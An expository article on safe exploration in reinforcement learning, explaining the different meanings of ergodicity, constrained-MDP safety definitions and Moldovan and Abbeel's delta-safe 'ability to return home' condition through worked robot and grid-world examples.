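# Ergodicity-based safety for learning agents, and why it does not extend cleanly to several agents

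## Markov decision processes and the meanings of ergodicity

Safe exploration is the problem of letting an agent learn by trial and error when some errors are permanent. A robot helicopter has to try its controls to learn them, but some attempts end in a crash that leaves it unable to fly again. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn from rewards, have proposed several formal definitions of "safe" for this setting. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) made the influential proposal that the agent should remain able, with high probability, to return to where it started. This definition is based on ergodicity, a property that most theory of exploration assumes. The word has several meanings, which stop being equivalent when an environment contains damage that nobody can repair.

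### A robot as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of an agent that acts step by step in an uncertain environment. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, illustrates it with a robot that collects empty cans in an office. The robot has two *states*, high battery and low battery. Its *actions* in either state are to search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also drive to its base and recharge. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state for every state and action. The *rewards* are one point for each can and minus three points whenever the battery runs out and a person has to rescue and recharge the robot.

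| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | high | α | cans found by searching |
| high | search | low | 1 − α | cans found by searching |
| high | wait | high | 1 | cans received by waiting |
| low | search | low | β | cans found by searching |
| low | search | high (after rescue) | 1 − β | −3 |
| low | wait | low | 1 | cans received by waiting |
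| low | recharge | high | 1 | 0 |

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that affects the future. If old batteries drained faster, the state would have to include the battery's age.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, for instance "search when high, recharge when low". To compare policies, we need a single number that summarizes a whole stream of rewards. One option is the average reward per step over a long run. Another is the discounted sum, which multiplies a reward *k* steps ahead by γ^(k−1), where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, one point per step forever adds up to 10, and the point received on the fiftieth step contributes less than a hundredth of a point. Discounting therefore gives little weight to a loss far in the future, even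 a permanent one.

### Exploration and the need to undo mistakes

A robot that knew every number in the table could compute its best policy without leaving the base, but a learner lacks the numbers and can get them only by acting. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, describe the resulting trade-off between exploitation (taking the action that looks best so far) and exploration (trying another that may turn out better). A learner that explores too little may never find the best policy, while one that explores too much collects little reward while it explores.

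Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, resolved the trade-off between exploration and exploitation with a deliberately optimistic model. Their algorithm, R-MAX, starts with a complete but mostly inaccurate model of the environment. An action counts as unknown in a given state until the agent has tried it there a set number of times. In the model, every unknown action leads to a fictitious state where the agent stays forever and receives the maximum possible reward on every step. The agent computes the best policy for this model and follows it. Once an action is known, the agent replaces the fictitious transition with the frequencies it has observed and recomputes the policy. The algorithm needs no separate rule for when to explore, because the model assigns a high value to unknown actions. The agent therefore tries them unless the known part of the environment already gives about as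 much reward.

Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, R-MAX comes within 2ε of the best average reward that can be guaranteed by any policy whose average reward settles near its long-run value within *T* steps. The number of steps R-MAX needs is polynomial in *T*, 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

The proof depends on payback. The agent may earn next to nothing while it learns, and it makes up the loss by exploiting for so long afterwards that the poor start hardly moves the average. Kearns and Singh write that a learner can recover from its "youthful mistakes" when only the long-run average counts. (Under discounting it cannot, because early rewards weigh most, and they settle there for a policy that is near-optimal from wherever the learner has ended up.)

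Suppose the can-collecting robot runs R-MAX. It will repeatedly search on a low battery because at first it does not know what happens when it does. Each time the battery dies, the robot loses three points and somebody carries it home, so it can keep learning. Without a rescuer, it would stay stranded after the first flat battery. A flat battery is then a *trap*, which is a state or set of states that the agent cannot leave whatever it does. The proof for R-MAX uses at least (4*NTR*/ε)³ trials of each action, where *N* is the number of states and *R* is the maximum reward. For two states, *T* = 10, *R* = 1 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 512 million. A practical version would use far fewer trials than this worst case, but even a handful is too many if one failure ends the run.

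Moldovan and Abbeel write that such guarantees cease to hold where ergodicity fails. Strictly, the theorem still holds, but its guarantee can become almost useless. Brafman and Tennenholtz score a policy by the reward it collects from the worst possible starting state, so if one state is a trap that yields no reward, every policy scores zero. They defend this choice with an example in which one action is right in some state and any other leads somewhere bad. A learner without prior knowledge has no reason to pick the right action the first time, and it can discover that action only by visiting the state many times. They therefore grant that their results are mainly of interest where every state stays reachable. Kearns and Singh change their benchmark in the same way when they drop their own version of the ergodicity assumption.

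A better algorithm would not help. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give a short argument for this, called "Heaven or Hell", in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. One action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and nothing the agent can observe beforehand distinguishes them. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the same point in terms of regret, the reward a learner loses relative to a benchmark, here the best fully informed policy. There are pairs of environments for which any learner's regret grows in proportion to time in at least one of them.

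Theorists therefore have to add something, and Plaut and colleagues list the usual additions: periodic resets to a starting state, an environment in which every state remains reachable, or a measure of regret that judges the learner only from its current state, whatever errors led there. By that last measure, an agent in Hell incurs no further regret, because nothing it does there makes any difference. In a smaller body of work, the agent has prior knowledge of the dangers or a mentor it can ask. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) likewise finds that nearly all work on sequential decisions assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that the agent can recover from any error.

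### Three conditions called "ergodic"

For Moldovan and Abbeel, an MDP is ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy. Textbooks call such an MDP *communicating*. The policy may differ for each pair of states, and the agent need never follow it. The can-collecting robot with a rescuer meets the condition, since searching takes it from high to low and recharging takes it back. The textbook definition requires only a nonzero chance of arrival, while Moldovan and Abbeel require certainty. The two conditions are equivalent in a finite MDP with known transition probabilities, because if the MDP is communicating, an agent that picks actions at random will eventually visit every state. Moldovan and Abbeel use this sense of ergodicity in their definition of safety.

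Much of the theory of learning uses a stricter definition of ergodicity. Under a stationary policy, whose choices depend only on the current state, an MDP becomes a Markov chain, a process that moves among states with fixed probabilities. A *recurrent class* is a set of states that the chain never leaves once it enters, and within which it keeps returning to every state. A *transient* state is one that the chain eventually leaves for good. In the stricter sense, an MDP is ergodic, or *recurrent*, if every stationary policy produces a chain that is a single recurrent class, with no transient states.

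Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback*, note that the definitions of recurrent and communicating MDPs differ in one word, with "every" policy for the first and "some" policy for the second. Every recurrent MDP is communicating, but the can-collecting robot shows that the reverse fails. Under the policy "always wait", a high battery stays high and a low battery stays low, so the chain has two recurrent classes. Arora and colleagues point out that in an MDP without randomness, two different states in which the agent can stay put are enough for this to happen.

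Definitions of ergodicity also differ in their details. *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses the definition above. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) also requires the chain to be aperiodic, which rules out chains that can return to a state only at multiples of some fixed number of steps. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) notes that the term does not require aperiodicity in the mathematical field of ergodic theory. Kearns and Singh allow each policy some transient states beside its single recurrent class, a condition usually called *unichain*. This matters for safety because an environment in which every policy ends in the same trap is also unichain.

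The loosest condition in common use is that the process is *weakly communicating*, meaning that it consists of a closed set of states, each reachable from every other, plus states that are transient under every policy. This excludes exactly the traps that the agent could have avoided. Regret theory still relies on this condition. *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process* (2026) studies a learner that gets one uninterrupted run, and also assumes it.

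Another meaning of ergodicity comes from statistical physics and economics. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) calls the rewards under a fixed policy ergodic if their average over time in one endless run equals their average over many runs at a single moment. The paper proves that the two averages agree in the long run if the chain is aperiodic, it has only one recurrent class, and each reward depends only on the current transition. Every run then visits the same states in the same proportions.

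The averages can also differ where there is no trap. Baumann and colleagues use a game in which an agent bets all its wealth on each toss of a fair coin, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. If the agent starts with 100, the four equally likely outcomes after two tosses are 225, 90, 90 and 36. The mean has risen to 110.25, but three of the four outcomes are losses. With each toss, the mean grows by 5% while a typical agent's wealth shrinks by about 5%. No toss is irreversible, since a run of heads could always restore the money. The averages can also differ when transition probabilities change over time, as they do when other agents are learning in the same environment.

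### The delivery robot

Baumann and colleagues open with an example that contains a trap. A delivery robot earns 100 points for each delivery and loses one point per time step. The safe route takes 20 steps, so a trip earns 80 points. The direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where each trip carries a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. A completed trip earns 90 points, and the average over all attempts is 0.99 × 90, or about 89.

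The direct route is better on that comparison, but the robot survives *n* direct trips with probability 0.99ⁿ, which falls to one half after about 69 trips and to less than 1% after 500. A robot that always takes the direct route completes 99 trips on average and earns about 8,900 points over its working life. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and continues to earn more.

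The figure of 89 is misleading because it covers only a robot that is still working. When wrecked robots are included, the expected total on the direct route is lower than on the safe route from the 23rd trip onward. Unlike in the coin game, then, maximizing ordinary expected value over a long enough horizon favors the right route. Discounting can reverse this result. If each trip counts for γ times as much as the one before, the direct route has the higher discounted value whenever γ is below about 0.92. Baumann and colleagues consider it an open question how discounting relates to ergodicity in reinforcement learning.

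The destroyed state connects the three conditions. No policy leads from it back to a working robot, so the MDP is not communicating. It is not recurrent either, because on the safe route a working robot works forever and a wrecked one stays wrecked, which makes two recurrent classes. On the direct route, the two reward averages differ. Averaged across many robots, the first trip earns 89 points, but any one robot followed forever averages zero because it will almost surely be destroyed. Baumann and colleagues also define a looser, asymptotic version of reward ergodicity, which compares the averages only after a very long time. The direct route satisfies this version, since by then all the robots are wrecks and both averages are zero. Agreement between the averages is therefore no evidence of safety, whereas the communicating condition fails here because a destroyed robot cannot be recovered,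 which is what matters to its owner.

The calculations so far assume that the risk is known to be 1%, but a learning agent doesn't know this. R-MAX would send the robot through the crowd until it had made enough trips to estimate the risk, and its chance of surviving 300 trips is about 5%. To do better, the agent has to reason about dangers it has not yet met, so Moldovan and Abbeel give it a *belief*, a probability distribution over possible transition probabilities, which it updates as it observes more. Suppose the robot starts with even odds between a harmless crowd and one that carries the 1% risk. After 69 trips without incident, the probability of the dangerous hypothesis has dropped only from one half to about one third, and the robot has had to risk itself on every trip. If its beliefs about different states were independent, it could learn about the crowd only by driving through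 it. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore allow beliefs that link different states, so that the robot might judge the crowd from what it sees on quieter streets.

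## Definitions of safety based on costs, states and probabilities

Most research on safe reinforcement learning defines safety separately from return. Researchers add to the MDP a cost that measures harm, and limit the cost that a policy may incur. In the resulting constrained MDP, the agent should collect as much reward as it can without exceeding the limit. The limit can apply to the average across runs, to every run or to each step, and the same policy can count as safe under one of these choices and unsafe under another. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects the common formulations and shows how they relate.

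### The common constraints

Suppose each run lasts from step 0 to step *H*. At step *t* the agent is in state sₜ and takes action aₜ, which incurs a cost c(sₜ, aₜ) between 0 and 1. The designer marks a set of states *U* as unsafe and chooses a limit ξ. E is the average over the runs that a policy produces, and P is a probability over those runs. 1[sₜ ∈ U] equals 1 if the state is unsafe and 0 otherwise.

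| Definition | Requirement on the policy |
|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ξ |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | E[Σ γᵗ 1[sₜ ∈ U]] ≤ ξ |
| Joint chance constraint | P[sₜ ∈ U for some t] ≤ ξ |
| Expected cost at each step | E[c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ξₜ for every t |
| Almost-sure cumulative cost | P[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξ] = 1 |
| Almost-sure cost at each step | P[c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξₜ] = 1 for every t |

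"Almost sure" means with probability 1. Wachi and colleagues count seven formulations because they treat the fixed and changing limits in the last row as separate problems. A changing limit would suit a car on a road where the speed limit varies.

Expected cumulative cost is among the most popular definitions, largely because it has the same mathematical form as the reward. If cost and reward share a discount rate, an algorithm can subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and solve the result as an ordinary MDP. It then raises the multiple while the policy's expected cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below the limit. With discounting, the definition gives little weight to harm far in the future.

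None of the formulas specifies whether the limit applies only to the final policy or also to every policy the agent tries during training. This matters a great deal for a learner. Wachi and colleagues list 18 algorithms that learn by acting in the environment under a limit on expected cumulative cost, and only one has a guarantee of safety during training. Of the eight algorithms they list for a fixed limit on cost at each step that must hold almost surely, seven have such a guarantee.

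### How the constraints are related

Wachi and colleagues say that one formulation transforms into another if we can rewrite every constraint of the first type as a constraint of the second type without changing which policies satisfy it. For example, we can transform a limit on visits to unsafe states into a limit on expected cumulative cost by setting the cost to 1 in every unsafe state and 0 elsewhere.

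Wachi and colleagues turn a cumulative limit into a limit at each step by tracking the remaining budget. Without discounting, the agent starts with a budget of ξ and subtracts each cost as it occurs. With discounting, it also divides the remainder by γ after each step. Costs are never negative, so a budget below zero cannot recover. The cumulative cost therefore stays within ξ exactly when no step's cost exceeds the remaining budget. An almost-sure limit on the total thus becomes an almost-sure limit on each step, and averaging over runs gives the corresponding result for expected costs.

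This equivalence is limited because the limit at each step depends on the cost the policy has already incurred. For example, a task may have two steps and a limit of 1 on the expected total cost. A policy that incurs a cost of 1 on the first step and 0 on the second complies, as does a policy that does the reverse. Fixed limits that allow both policies must be at least 1 on each step, but they would also allow a policy that incurs 1 on both steps, which exceeds the limit on the total. For almost-sure limits, an algorithm can include the remaining budget in the state, as Sauté RL (2022) does, so that the limit at each step becomes a function of the state. For expected costs, the limit applies to an average over all runs, which the agent cannot observe from its current run.

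The almost-sure definitions are stricter than the expected ones. If every run has a cost of at most ξ, the average cost is also at most ξ, but the average can stay within that limit even when some runs far exceed it. Wachi and colleagues note that the stricter definitions usually reduce the reward the agent can earn.

The chance constraint is harder to handle than any of the sums. It depends on whether anything went wrong during a run, whereas standard methods for MDPs need a total to which each step contributes separately. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026), which limits the probability that cumulative cost exceeds a threshold, describes two more difficulties. The set of compliant policies is generally nonconvex, which makes it hard to search, and a small error in the model can shift enough probability across the threshold to change whether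 a policy complies.

Researchers therefore often replace the chance constraint with a stricter condition that does have the form of a sum. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. For the steps of a run, this gives

P[sₜ ∈ U for some t] ≤ Σ P[sₜ ∈ U] = E[number of unsafe steps].

The equality holds because the average of 1[sₜ ∈ U] is the probability that the state at step *t* is unsafe. A policy that averages at most 0.05 unsafe steps per run therefore has at most a 5% chance of any unsafe step. Wachi and colleagues call the substitute a conservative approximation. It rules out every policy that violates the chance constraint, and also some that satisfy it.

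The gap can be wide when the agent cannot leave the unsafe state. The delivery robot on the direct route has a 1% chance of destruction on each trip, so its risk over ten trips is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If the designer marks "destroyed" as an unsafe state and counts it after every trip, a robot wrecked on the second trip counts nine times. The expected count is then 0.53, so Boole's inequality bounds the risk at 53%, more than five times the true figure. If the designer counts only the trip that destroys the robot, the expected count falls to the true 9.6%. The bound is exact whenever no run contains more than one unsafe step.

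### Two policies with the same expected cost

Suppose a step is unsafe when the delivery robot is on the roadway, each trip takes 100 steps, and there is no discounting. Under policy A, the robot has a 1% chance on each trip of spending all 100 steps on the roadway, and otherwise it stays on the sidewalk. Under policy B, the robot crosses the road on every trip and spends one step on it. Both policies average one unsafe step per trip, so any limit on expected cumulative cost allows both or rules out both.

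| Requirement | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected unsafe steps at most 1 | satisfied (1) | satisfied (1) |
| Chance of any unsafe step at most 5% | satisfied (1%) | violated (100%) |
| Almost surely at most 1 unsafe step | violated (100 possible) | satisfied (always 1) |
| Expected unsafe steps at most 0.05 | violated (1) | violated (1) |

The chance constraint and the almost-sure budget give opposite results. The chance constraint suits harm that can happen in a single step, such as a collision with a truck, while the budget suits harm that builds up with exposure, such as overheating. The Boole substitute for the 5% chance limit, in the last row, excludes policy A even though the true risk under A is only a fifth of the limit.

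Whether a policy meets a limit on expected cost at each step also depends on when costs occur. Policy A has an expected cost of 0.01 on every step. If the robot under policy B always crosses the road on the same step, the expected cost of that step is 1. If it crosses on a random step, the expected cost is 0.01 throughout. A per-step limit of 0.01 therefore allows crossing on a random step but forbids crossing on a fixed one, even though the robot spends the same time on the road.

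*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) describes two approaches that can change the objective instead of adding a limit. One of them, the worst-case criterion, selects the policy whose worst possible run is best. In the survey's example, one policy earns 311 on average and 44 at worst, while another earns 310 in both cases (ignoring a small term common to both policies). The criterion favors the second policy. It also favors policy B over policy A, however rare A's bad trips are.

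A worst-case criterion can make a learner so pessimistic that its caution could do more harm than good, as in an experiment near a simulated cliff that García and Fernández report. One variant ignores outcomes whose probability is below some threshold, but a threshold of 2% would exclude A's bad trips. Another variant takes the worst case over possible models of the environment when the transition probabilities are uncertain.

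A variance criterion maximizes E[R] − β Var[R], where *R* is the total reward and β sets the aversion to variability, or keeps the usual objective and limits Var[R]. If each unsafe step subtracts one point from the reward and nothing else varies, the variance is 99 under policy A and zero under policy B. But the variance would also be zero for a robot that spent every step of every trip on the roadway. García and Fernández add that variance penalizes unusually good outcomes as much as bad ones and can understate rare but severe events.

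In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) address how similar total costs can hide different patterns of harm. They compare two trajectories with similar totals, one of which stays in a forbidden zone for 8 steps in a row and the other for at most 3. To calculate their measure, expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), they divide the length of each trajectory's longest unbroken run of costly steps by the trajectory's total length. They then take the highest value in each batch of trajectories and average over batches. In their benchmarks, they average only the highest 10% of the batch values, separately for each third of training.

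For policies A and B, the length of the series matters less than the emphasis on extremes. With one trajectory per batch and a plain average, A scores 1 on 1% of trips and B scores 1/100 on every trip, so they tie again at 0.01. A's score rises to about 0.096 with ten trajectories per batch, and to 0.1 with single trajectories when only the highest tenth of values is averaged. B's score stays at 0.01 in both cases.

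Eckel and colleagues use EMCC to evaluate algorithms, not as a constraint. Their results show that it could not replace a cost limit. In one task, the agent should get as close as possible to the center of a circle without entering a costly zone, and the limit on total cost is 5. The algorithm TRPO-Lagrangian learned to drive straight through the zone at a cost of 9. Nine steps out of an episode of 50 give a ratio of 0.18, which was also TRPO-Lagrangian's EMCC in the last third of training. This was the best score of the five algorithms. The final policy of another algorithm, SAC-LB, incurred no cost, but its score was 0.57 because of long violations during exploration.

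### Definitions in use in 2026

Limiting expected cumulative cost remains a standard way to define safety. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to robots that learn while in operation, and requires each training episode's policy to satisfy the limit. Because the robot does not know its own dynamics exactly, the algorithm samples plausible models and looks for a policy that keeps the expected cost within a tightened limit in all of them. The theory also needs a safe policy to start from, meaning one that satisfies the limit, with some margin, under every model compatible with the robot's prior knowledge. Vignola and colleagues write that without prior knowledge, nobody can certify any policy as safe. "Heaven or Hell" illustrates the same point. Because the guarantee concerns the average cost of each episode's policy, policy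 A would pass under a limit of 1.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend a training method to chance constraints and test it on a humanoid robot and a small drone. These constraints require the state to stay in a safe set for the whole episode with at least a chosen probability. For the walking humanoid, for example, the base of the body must stay at least 0.67 meters above the ground. Training directly on the chance constraint tended to stall, possibly because the signal is very sparse, so they instead trained with a constraint on an additive cost derived from Boole's inequality. They note that this additive constraint is sufficient for the chance constraint but not necessary.

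They also found that discounting the cost gave better results, although it weakens the link to the chance constraint. The humanoid makes 50 decisions per second in ten-second episodes, or 500 steps per episode. By their formula, with γ = 0.99, a cost limit meant to keep the risk below ξ then guarantees only that the risk stays below about 30ξ. A designer can compensate by tightening the limit, which makes the agent more cautious.

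In experiments by Mestres and colleagues, the method led to far fewer violations than the widely used algorithm PPO when both trained on the same reward. On a squatting task, PPO did about as well when its reward included a safety penalty with a suitable weight, but the right weight depends heavily on the task. They acknowledge that the experiments did not meet some assumptions of their theorems, including the required number of trial runs. The robots were safer in practice than guaranteed by the proven bounds, which are loose.

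Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, combine a hard prohibition on a set of states with a robustness requirement that the agent should lose little reward even if disturbances change the transitions. They apply these ideas to a simulated quadcopter and to a language model that handles customer relations.

In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) call an action unsafe in a given state if it has any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state. In their experiments, the share of safe choices can be a poor predictor of the share of safe runs. In Frozen Lake, a grid world with holes in the ice, they retrained a safe policy for a second task without safeguards. On the original task, the retrained policy still chose a safe action in 88% of the states where a mistake was possible, but only 10% of its runs were safe. In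 another grid world, a policy chose a safe action in 93% of such states, and every run was safe. The difference depends on which states the policy visits.

These labels cover only the next step. An action can count as safe even if it leads to a state where every action ends in a hole. Anisimov and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every state where a mistake is possible also offers a safe action. To check that assumption, a designer has to work out what the agent could still do from each state.

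### What happens and what could still happen

In each of two hypothetical buildings, a robot can drive down a ramp into a cellar and work there indefinitely without damage. It can drive back up in the first building, but the ramp in the second is too steep to climb. Under a policy that sends the robot down and keeps it in the cellar, it passes through the same states at the same costs in both buildings, so any limit on costs, visits or probabilities is met in both or in neither. The worst run, the variance and the longest series of unsafe steps are also the same. But if the owner recalls the robot, it can return only from the first building.

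All these measures depend only on the runs that a policy produces. The ability to return also depends on actions that the policy never takes, so two environments can differ in whether the agent could return even when the policy produces the same runs in both.

Temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing behavior over time, makes this distinction precise. Wachi and colleagues note that some researchers write safety constraints in linear temporal logic (LTL). An LTL formula describes a single run, using operators such as G ("always") and F ("eventually"). A system satisfies the formula if all its runs do. Computation tree logic (CTL) adds the operators A ("on all paths") and E ("on some path"). A CTL formula concerns the whole tree of paths that branch from a state, as *Towards realistic large random models of labeled transition systems* (2026) explains.

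Returnability has the form AG EF *home*, which means that at every moment on every path, some path leads home. *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) gives the same formula, with "reset" in place of "home", as an example of an important property that LTL cannot express.

Every run that a robot could make in the building with the steep ramp is also possible in the building with the usable ramp, because blocking the way up only removes runs. Any LTL formula that holds for all runs in the building with the usable ramp must therefore hold for all runs in the building with the steep one. But AG EF *home* is true of the building with the usable ramp and false of the other, so no LTL formula is equivalent to AG EF *home*.

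The LTL formula GF *home* requires the robot to keep coming home, not just to be able to. A robot that chooses to stay in the cellar violates this formula even if it could drive up the ramp at any time. CTL cannot express every LTL property, and its path operators cover possibility but not probability. Moldovan and Abbeel require the agent to have a return policy that succeeds with sufficient probability.

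Some researchers limit harm at each step and separately require that the agent be able to return safely. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) presents an algorithm, SafeMDP, that keeps two sets of states. The first contains every state that meets a safety threshold according to the agent's current estimates. The second contains only those that the agent can also reach safely and from which it can safely return to the states it already trusted. The agent visits only states in the second set.

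A designer might instead label the cellar with the steep ramp as an unsafe state, but would first have to work out whether any sequence of moves leads home from it. Such labels can also be too coarse, as Moldovan and Abbeel show with a case in which a safe and an unsafe policy use the same state. A graded cost works better. If we know the transition probabilities, we can define v(s) as the highest probability of getting home from state *s* under any policy, and give each state a cost of 1 − v(s). An exploring policy is then δ-safe exactly when the expected cost of the agent's state at the recall time is at most 1 − δ.

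The return condition limits an expected cost, so García and Fernández classify it as a constrained criterion. Wachi and colleagues list it among the formulations that their framework does not cover. Both choices are defensible, because the condition has the form of a cost constraint, but its cost function comes from solving a second planning problem, for a return policy that the agent may never use. A learning agent cannot compute v(s), so it has to use its belief to estimate its chance of returning.

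## Safety as the ability to return home

Moldovan and Abbeel give two examples of how people practice dangerous skills. A careful skier does not go down a slope into a valley that has no lift back up, and a novice flies a model helicopter low enough that it would land safely if shut down. Their definition of safety turns this caution into a condition on policies.

### The condition

An exploring policy πₒ is δ-safe, for a home state s₀ and a recall time *T*, if there is a return policy πᵣ such that

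E_β [ E_πₒ [ P(πᵣ reaches s₀ from S_T) ] ] ≥ δ.

S_T is the agent's state when it is recalled. The innermost term, P, is the probability, in one model of the environment, that the return policy gets the agent home from S_T. E_πₒ averages this probability over the states where the exploring policy could have left the agent in that model. E_β then averages over the models, weighted by the belief β.

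Suppose a rover is exploring a hillside, and its belief assigns probability 0.7 to firm soil and 0.3 to loose soil. When the rover is recalled, it is either on a plateau or in a gully.

| Soil | Place at recall | Probability of being there | Probability of return from there |
|---|---|---|---|
| firm (0.7) | plateau | 0.9 | 1 |
| firm (0.7) | gully | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| loose (0.3) | plateau | 0.6 | 1 |
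| loose (0.3) | gully | 0.4 | 0.1 |

On firm soil the rover gets home with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98, and on loose soil with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. The average over the belief is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.64, or about 0.88. The exploring policy is therefore safe at δ = 0.85 and unsafe at δ = 0.9.

The outward and return journeys must take place in the same model. Averaging them separately would give the rover a 0.19 probability of ending up in the gully and a 0.59 probability of getting out of it, for a return probability of 0.92. This is too high, because the loose soil that makes the rover slide into the gully also keeps it there.

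### What each part does

The belief is needed because nobody can guarantee a return in every conceivable environment, as "Heaven or Hell" shows. Averaging over the belief lets a harmless model offset a dangerous one. Suppose the delivery robot considers it equally likely that the crowd is harmless or that each trip through it carries a 1% risk of destruction. If the recall comes after *n* trips through the crowd, the robot gets home with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99ⁿ. At δ = 0.95 it may make ten trips, whereas a robot that knew the risk was 1% could make only five. At δ = 0.5 there is no limit, because the harmless model alone contributes 0.5.

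The agent updates its belief as it explores, so a move that is unsafe now may become safe later. Moldovan and Abbeel show this in grid worlds where every square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop any distance but climb only one level per move, and it sees only the heights of neighboring squares. In one world, it first rejects a move because it knows of no way back, then makes the move after seeing more of the map.

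The exploring policy is separate from the return policy so that the agent can explore without constantly going home, as long as it remains able to. The condition does not specify what the exploring policy should maximize. Moldovan and Abbeel choose, among δ-safe policies, one that maximizes reward plus a bonus for visiting poorly known parts of the environment. This objective covers R-MAX and similar algorithms.

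The recall time fixes the moment at which the return has to begin. In the helicopter example, this could be when fuel runs low. Moldovan and Abbeel usually assume that *T* is random, with a probability of 1 − γ on each step that exploration stops there, though they also allow a fixed time. In their grid worlds γ is 0.99, so a recall comes after roughly 100 steps on average. Informally, they describe a δ-safe helicopter as able to land with probability δ whenever the experiment ends. The formula is weaker than this, because it averages over recall times. With γ = 0.99, a policy that is sure to enter a trap at step 200 still gets home with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 0.87. (The agent in their algorithm makes a new plan after every step, and would reject the fatal move once it was due.)

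The return policy must be the same in every model and must work from whatever state the agent is in when it is recalled. It succeeds if the agent reaches home at least once, no matter how long that takes or what happens on the way. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) also requires the agent to stay within a trusted set of states and actions as it returns.

Full ergodicity would require that the agent can get from any state to any other. Being able to return to a single home state is enough for safety, because from there the agent can go anywhere it could have gone at the start, and it has lost only time. If every state is reachable from every other in all models that the belief allows, every exploring policy is δ-safe for every δ, so the condition imposes no restriction.

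δ sets how much risk the designer accepts. Moldovan and Abbeel consider δ = 1 too strict for most environments, since there is nearly always a tiny chance that an unlucky sequence of events will break the system. In one of their grid worlds, moving east uncovers a lot of the map, but the way back is blocked if an unseen square has one particular height out of five. The agent could therefore return with probability 0.8, so the move is allowed at δ = 0.8 and forbidden at δ = 1. In practice, their algorithm makes the move only when δ is 0.6 or less, because it overestimates the risk by a factor of two.

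### Three simpler definitions that fail

The return condition began as one of three proposals in a 2011 workshop paper, where Moldovan and Abbeel suggested that different applications need different definitions of safe exploration. A robot that crawls through rubble after an earthquake should avoid places where it would get stuck, which is the idea behind the return condition. A chemical plant that experiments with its settings should keep its expected revenue high enough to cover its costs. A helicopter should stay within a list of safe states, since experienced pilots can specify the speeds and angles from which it would land safely if the controls were shut off. The 2012 paper made the first proposal its main definition and kept the other two as optional constraints.

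The list of safe states suits the helicopter because an expert can write it down, but it fails as a general definition. Moldovan and Abbeel give a counterexample in which two policies start with the same action, which goes well with probability 0.8, and then pass through the same state. One policy runs no further risk, so it is safe at δ = 0.8. The other keeps repeating an action with a 10% chance of ending in a trap, so it is certain to end up there. The designer cannot label the shared state safe or unsafe, because a safe policy and an unsafe one both pass through it.

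In this example, the designer could still separate the two policies by forbidding the repeated action. That does not work when an action is acceptable a few times but too dangerous after that. Suppose a robot's route crosses a weak bridge and returns to the base by a safe road. Each crossing has a 10% chance of collapsing the bridge and destroying the robot. The robot can still get home with probability 0.9² = 0.81 after two crossings and 0.9³ = 0.729 after three. At δ = 0.8, it may cross twice but not three times, although the action and its risk are the same each time.

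Adding the number of crossings to the state and forbidding the third would be stricter than the return condition, which averages over runs. For example, a policy that tosses a coin at the start, then crosses three times on heads and stays at home on tails, has a return probability of (0.729 + 1)/2, or about 0.86, so it is safe at δ = 0.8. Whether the third crossing is acceptable therefore depends on what the policy does in runs where the robot stays at home. No label on a state or action can express this dependence, however much history the state includes, so Moldovan and Abbeel conclude that safety has to be a property of policies.

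A different simplification is to require only that some way back exists. The models in which some return policy is certain to succeed would need a total probability of at least δ. Moldovan and Abbeel reject this condition with a case in which the agent leaves home for a place with two exits. The left exit leads home in one model and the right exit in the other, and the two models are equally likely. A way back exists in both, so the condition holds even at δ = 1. But the agent doesn't know which exit leads home, so if the wrong one is a trap, it returns with probability 0.5 whichever it picks. With ten exits, each equally likely to be the only one that leads home, the condition would still hold, but the agent would return with probability 0.1.

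The two conditions differ in the order of their quantifiers. In the simpler one, each model may have its own return policy, as if the agent learned which model was true before heading home. In the δ-safe condition, the agent must use the same return policy for all models. The difference does not matter when mistakes on the way home are reversible. If the wrong exit were a dead end from which the agent could walk back, a return policy that chose an exit at random each time would eventually get it home in either model.

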